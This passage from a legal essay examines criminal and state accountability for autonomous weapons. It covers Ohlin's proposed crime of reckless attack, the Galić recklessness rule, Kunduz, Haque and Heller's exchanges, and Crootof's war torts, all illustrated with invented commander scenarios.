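Ohlin rejects the premise that the machine's independence breaks the commander's link to the killing. Most of Human Rights Watch's other premises still hold. A robot without a guilty mind still commits no crime, so its commander cannot have command responsibility for one, and the prosecutor must still prove the commander's own state of mind. Ohlin's argument is about criminal liability, so it does not remove immunity from civil suits. Human Rights Watch could accept his whole account and still want a ban, because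 it has other objections, including the risk of an arms race and the indignity of being killed by a machine.

One comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons seems unfair to the weapons. When a soldier commits a crime that his commander could not have expected, the soldier can stand trial, but a robot cannot. This difference matters if the soldier murders prisoners. But if he honestly mistakes civilians for fighters, he isn't guilty of intentionally attacking civilians, and the American military charged nobody over Kunduz. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues against rejecting these weapons because they are not human, an idea he finds in nearly every critique of them. He also considers the accountability gap overstated.

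Human Rights Watch is working for a treaty that ensures meaningful human control, alongside Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations that it co-founded. Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the UN mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block a treaty because decisions require consensus. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

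### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the existing doctrines to machines. They focus mainly on decision-support systems such as Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to help identify targets. A human makes the final decision, so these are not autonomous weapons, but Scharf and Bazzy argue that human control can be an illusion. Operators may accept a system's recommendations uncritically, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and may have little time to question them.

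They first propose treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate", so that the people in charge of it could have command responsibility even if it is highly autonomous. They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too. They also propose that people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely should face a form of accessory liability for the acts of "digital co-perpetrators". They prefer both ideas to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

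If courts extended these proposals to autonomous weapons, they could convict many more people. The commander in version C knows the error rate and relies on the munition anyway. The commander who never opened the test report should have known what his digital subordinate was likely to do.

The obvious objection is that both doctrines were made for people, who can understand an order, refuse it and commit a crime. To treat a munition as a subordinate, a court would have to drop the requirement that the subordinate commit a crime, or pretend that the munition had a guilty mind. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite Guido Acquaviva, who notes that article 28 is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it is centred on humans. It is also a stretch to call a developer a commander if he can't give orders to the army that bought the weapon or stop an attack.

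The idea of a digital co-perpetrator has a similar problem, since software does not share anyone's plan. The label may also be unnecessary. The commander in version C would be guilty because of the rule that knowingly relying on a dangerous system is enough, and states could adopt that rule without pretending that the system was his accomplice. Ohlin avoids this pretence by treating the commander as the perpetrator, but the prosecutor then has to prove that the commander had a perpetrator's state of mind.

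## Why recklessness is the weak point

Ohlin concedes a weakness in proving the commander's state of mind. Many autonomous-weapon cases will depend on recklessness, and international criminal law has struggled to develop a coherent theory or workable practice for prosecuting reckless crimes.

Autonomous weapons make such cases likely, because a commander who doesn't know which people a munition will attack has no belief about whether they are civilians and knows only the weapon's error rate. Unless he wants civilians dead or knows that the weapon has gone badly wrong, a prosecutor can usually prove no more than that he knew of a risk and took it.

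Treating someone who was reckless as being as culpable as someone who set out to kill also raises a moral problem. Crootof cites Ohlin's article on this tension and reports that he suggests a graduated scheme of offences. Domestic law similarly separates murder from manslaughter.

Ohlin opposes reading the existing crime of "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians to include reckless attacks, although this would be quicker. A court could adopt that reading because many civil-law lawyers already count *dolus eventualis* as a kind of intent.

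### How recklessness entered the law of targeting

The Yugoslavia tribunal did something close to this in 2003, when its trial judges convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to "wilfully" make civilians the object of attack, and the judges held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The appeals judges agreed in 2006. By 2013, the trial judges in the Prlić case described it as settled that intent includes *dolus eventualis* but not negligence. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles material on international crimes, reproduces the passage.

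Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, traces the Galić rule to a single source, a commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The judges accepted its explanation of "wilfully" without discussing it. The commentary relied on a survey of national definitions, which differ, and on another of its own passages, about prisoners and other people in the enemy's hands. Cox objects that a guard normally has no reason to use force against a prisoner, whereas a soldier choosing a target is doing his job. A rule for guards who recklessly endanger prisoners may therefore not suit the soldier. Cox also argues that the judges announced the recklessness test without really applying it.

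In a 2013 abstract on Opinio Juris, Ohlin complains of a string of little-noticed decisions that redefined what it means to target civilians intentionally. He argues that the framers of the Rome Statute excluded *dolus eventualis* and that the negotiators of the Protocol never considered it. The first claim is strong because, under the Statute's default rule, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is hard to stretch to a consequence that merely might occur.

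The second is weaker, because negotiators who never discussed an idea did not reject it either. Adil Haque, another scholar of the laws of war, made a related point in the comments under Ohlin's Kunduz post on Opinio Juris, asking whether any of the Protocol's 174 parties had publicly rejected the tribunal's reading. Ohlin could not say, but he thought "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack plainly meant doing so on purpose. Another commenter asked whether any court martial had ever convicted a soldier of this crime for recklessness. Haque replied that states may prosecute the same conduct under their own law, and that the United States and Britain punish reckless killings of civilians as murder or manslaughter. The lack of war crimes convictions is therefore weak evidence against the tribunal's reading.

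### Ten fighters and one civilian

Ohlin's main objection to a wider definition of intent is its effect on lawful attacks. His example is a lawful strike on an apartment, aimed at ten fighters and practically certain to kill one civilian.

If a prosecutor nevertheless charges the attackers with intentionally attacking civilians, the charge should fail, because the object of their attack was the fighters. But if a court rules that people intend any harm they knowingly risk, it would find that the attackers intended the civilian's death, since they were almost sure it would happen. Ohlin thinks the "object" of an attack also depends on what the attacker intends, so under this definition she is also an object of the attack. The court can then convict without asking whether her death was excessive.

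If recklessness were enough to convict someone of attacking civilians, the proportionality rule would have almost no effect. Anyone who weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage has already foreseen the deaths, and would be guilty even if the attack was proportionate. In a 2012 post on Opinio Juris, Ohlin accepted that criminal law may punish less than humanitarian law forbids, but he thought it would be odd for criminal law to punish somebody who had complied with humanitarian law.

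This rests on the doctrine of double effect, a principle from moral theology. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees as a side effect of pursuing a good end, if the good is important enough, but may not cause the same harm as his end or his means. Suppose one pilot bombs an arms factory, knowing that ten people next door will die, and another bombs the ten neighbours to frighten the factory's workers into staying at home. If the neighbours survive, the first pilot has still done what he set out to do, but the second has failed. Ohlin argues that the rule on collateral damage rests on this doctrine, and that a law which treats foreseen deaths as intended ones undermines it.

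The apartment example shows that the proportionality rule can't sensibly work with a very wide definition of intent. That point doesn't depend on the doctrine of double effect being true. Many philosophers reject the doctrine, and one commenter on the 2013 abstract suspected that armies rely on too generous a version of it.

It shows less about autonomous weapons. The civilian in the apartment dies because she is near the target, whereas the four people in the invented case are the target. Their deaths don't help the commander, but they aren't a side effect of hitting a fighter either. A court could punish recklessness about who the target is without also punishing the apartment strike, and Haque argued roughly this in reply to Ohlin.

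### Kunduz

The attack on the hospital at Kunduz was also a case of mistaken identity. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the lack of criminal charges inexplicable and said there were precedents for prosecuting recklessness as a war crime. Ohlin replied to him in a post on Opinio Juris.

The gunship's targeting system had gone wrong after the crew manoeuvred to avoid ground fire, and the crew either had no list of protected sites on board or did not check it. Once the attack began, hospital staff and officials of Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran the hospital, called and texted the American military to get the attack stopped, but there was a long delay. At least one commander hesitated, apparently because friendly troops might still have been in danger.

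Ohlin left it to a court to decide whether all this amounted to recklessness, and his readers disagreed about the facts. One cited the Pentagon's finding that the air and ground commanders had no good reason to think the building was military. The building was T-shaped, as their target was supposed to be, but so were others in the area. Another replied that the crew honestly believed they were attacking the enemy, and that no American jury would convict them. If the crew never doubted the target, they were at most negligent, however careless they had been.

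Ohlin did not think the Rome Statute covered the attack even if it was reckless, so he proposed that states create a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Its text would use the word "recklessly", and the meaning of "intentionally" would stay unchanged. The crime would place on attacking forces a duty that courts would define case by case. Having two crimes would mark the moral difference between killing civilians deliberately and recklessly risking their lives.

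Extending the new crime to commanders who release autonomous weapons is an inference, since Kunduz involved a crewed aircraft. It seems fair because Ohlin suggested graduated offences in his article about those weapons. The crime may even fit these commanders better, because they can read a test report at a desk, while the Kunduz crew had to make its choices under fire.

### Haque and Heller reply

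Haque thought Ohlin had applied recklessness to the wrong part of the crime. On Haque's account, a person recklessly attacks civilians if he directs an attack at people who are in fact civilians and disregards a grave risk that they are. He must still aim at them. The attackers in the apartment case aim at the fighters and would not go after the civilian if she ran outside.

Ohlin answered that aiming at someone involves purpose while knowingly harming her involves only knowledge, and that a wider definition of intent would erase this distinction. But he accepted that Haque's scheme was coherent and avoided this problem, so long as recklessness concerned only the target's status. He still objected that "intentionally" would need two meanings in one provision, and that courts might not limit the looser meaning to the target's status. Haque said he had never claimed to find the crime in the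 Rome Statute. He was describing the tribunal's version, and he faults the Statute for leaving it out.

Kevin Jon Heller replied on Opinio Juris in *Thoughts on Jens's Post about the Kunduz Attack*. He set recklessness aside because the Rome Statute does not punish it, and asked whether counting knowledge as intent would cause the same trouble. He thinks it would not, because the crime of attacking civilians does not require anyone to be harmed. It consists of an act, directing an attack at certain people, and a circumstance, that those people are civilians. The attacker must *mean* to do the act and *know* of the circumstance. Similarly, for the crime of using banned bullets, a soldier must mean to fire and must know what kind of bullets are in the gun. In the apartment example, the attackers know that the woman is a civilian but do not mean to attack her, so they are innocent of attacking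 civilians.

Ohlin accepted this, but pointed out that Heller had kept purpose in the crime. They agreed that the crime first requires a purpose to attack the people in question, and that other mental states can then be added. Ohlin complained that several chambers of the Yugoslavia tribunal had not made the first requirement explicit. Heller thought the Kunduz crew might well have been reckless, but saw no argument that they knew they were attacking civilians.

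### Convicting the commander

In version A of the invented case, the commander wants civilians killed, and everyone agrees that the commander is guilty. Proving this may be easier than critics fear. Heller finds it hard to imagine that an order or program to kill them would leave no trace in the machine's system.

In Version B, the commander is practically certain that the munition will mistake farmers for riflemen, so he has the knowledge that Heller's reading requires. But he must also mean to attack the farmers. His lawyer would say that he meant to attack fighters and that the farmers were collateral damage. Haque's test suggests that he did mean to attack the farmers, because he sends the munition knowing that it may well follow one across his field, whereas nobody would chase the woman who ran out of the apartment. He is probably guilty on the reading that Ohlin and Heller share, but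 their exchange did not cover weapons that pick their own targets, and in 2013 Ohlin was undecided about whether knowledge is enough.

The commander in version C, who knows of the 1-in-20 error rate, escapes liability under the Rome Statute, which Ohlin, Haque and Heller agree contains no crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Repeated attacks may help the prosecutor less than expected, because even if a long series is almost certain to kill a civilian by mistake, the chance in any single attack on one person is still 1 in 20. To prove knowledge, the prosecutor would probably have to persuade the court to treat the whole series as one attack.

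Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of the Protocol, the deployer could be convicted if the risk was unjustified. In the Blaškić case, the tribunal's appeals judges also held that a person who orders an act has a guilty mind if he is aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed in carrying it out. But a deployer who is unaware of the error rate commits no crime, and a 1 in 20 chance of error may not be a substantial likelihood.

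Ohlin's new crime would cover version C more directly, though only for attacks made after states had adopted it. Judges would also have to decide how much risk is too much. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo notes wide disagreement about what error rate would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate. An army's test results may also be a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in a different town. A commander who relied on them in good faith might not have been aware of the real risk.

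Some estimates of the accountability gap do not account for this difficulty. Crootof says that war crimes require "wilful" action, which she takes to include recklessness, and that the Rome Statute extends this standard to all serious violations. But the provision she quotes requires intent and knowledge. Heller's 2023 article also treats recklessness as enough for criminal responsibility, though it acknowledges in a footnote that the Statute generally requires more. If Ohlin is right about the Statute, both understate the gap at the International Criminal Court.

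### When nobody is at fault

Ohlin's proposal doesn't help in version D, because nobody was reckless. Crootof argues that nobody should be convicted, and that the state should answer for the harm instead.

She expects such cases to occur no matter how careful armies are. According to "normal accident" theory, complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will eventually fail, and in war an enemy is also trying to make them fail.

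Crootof opposes punishing negligence, although it would be the obvious way to find a defendant and there is a precedent. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly took to be an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof argues that lethal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and prosecutors would then bring cases for political reasons or not at all. She also doesn't think the rule could be confined to autonomous weapons, because it would be hard to explain why the same carelessness with an ordinary bomb was not a crime.

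Crootof would create "war torts", serious violations of humanitarian law for which a state is responsible whether or not any individual is guilty. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, whose accidental injuries to strangers led domestic courts to develop modern tort law. Criminal law is for conduct that society wants to stop altogether, whereas tort law can allow a useful but dangerous activity and make those responsible pay for the harm. She argues for strict liability, under which a state would be liable even if it had been careful.

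States may not agree to this. Crootof herself notes that they have shown little interest in international tort liability, and that most treaties to compensate victims of cross-border pollution never came into force. Another problem is that a war tort requires a violation of humanitarian law. If Abhimanyu Jain is right that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians, version D may involve no violation. The families would then get nothing unless the new rules also covered lawful accidents.

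Heller accepts that nobody is criminally responsible in such a case, but denies that this counts against autonomous weapons, because human soldiers' mistakes leave the same gap. A soldier who fires on a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it to be a tank, commits no war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who mistakes funeral mourners for Taliban fighters and attacks them. Heller therefore thinks the question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than people. He expects that machines will eventually make fewer, since they do not get frightened or angry.

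Bo rejects the comparison between human and machine error rates. Armies don't publish good figures on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so there is no good baseline for the machines. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate, since people choose and label the training data, software proposes targets, and other people approve them. In one account of the Israeli system Lavender, staff spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike. It makes little sense to ask whether a mistaken strike approved this way was a human or a machine error.

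Bo agrees that a gap already exists for human mistakes, but she objects to treating it as inevitable. She suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to cover failures in how they select targets. She expects the law to rely more on what people could foresee about a system's risks, and cites Ohlin on this. Heller answered Bo and his other critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

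They are partly answering different questions. An army that must send either a platoon or a munition into a town has to compare the two, and an accountability gap that exists either way is a poor reason to prefer the platoon. But soldiers' mistakes going unpunished is no reason to leave the law as it is. The comparison also matters in version C. If soldiers in the same street would misidentify 1 person in 10, a commander who sends a munition that misidentifies 1 in 20 may be taking a justified risk, which would not be reckless. To decide that, a court would need the figures on human error that Bo says are missing.

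Version D may also not last long for any one weapon. Heller points out that operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon they knew had acted unpredictably. But a commander who uses it again knows only that civilians might die, so the prosecutor would again have to prove recklessness.
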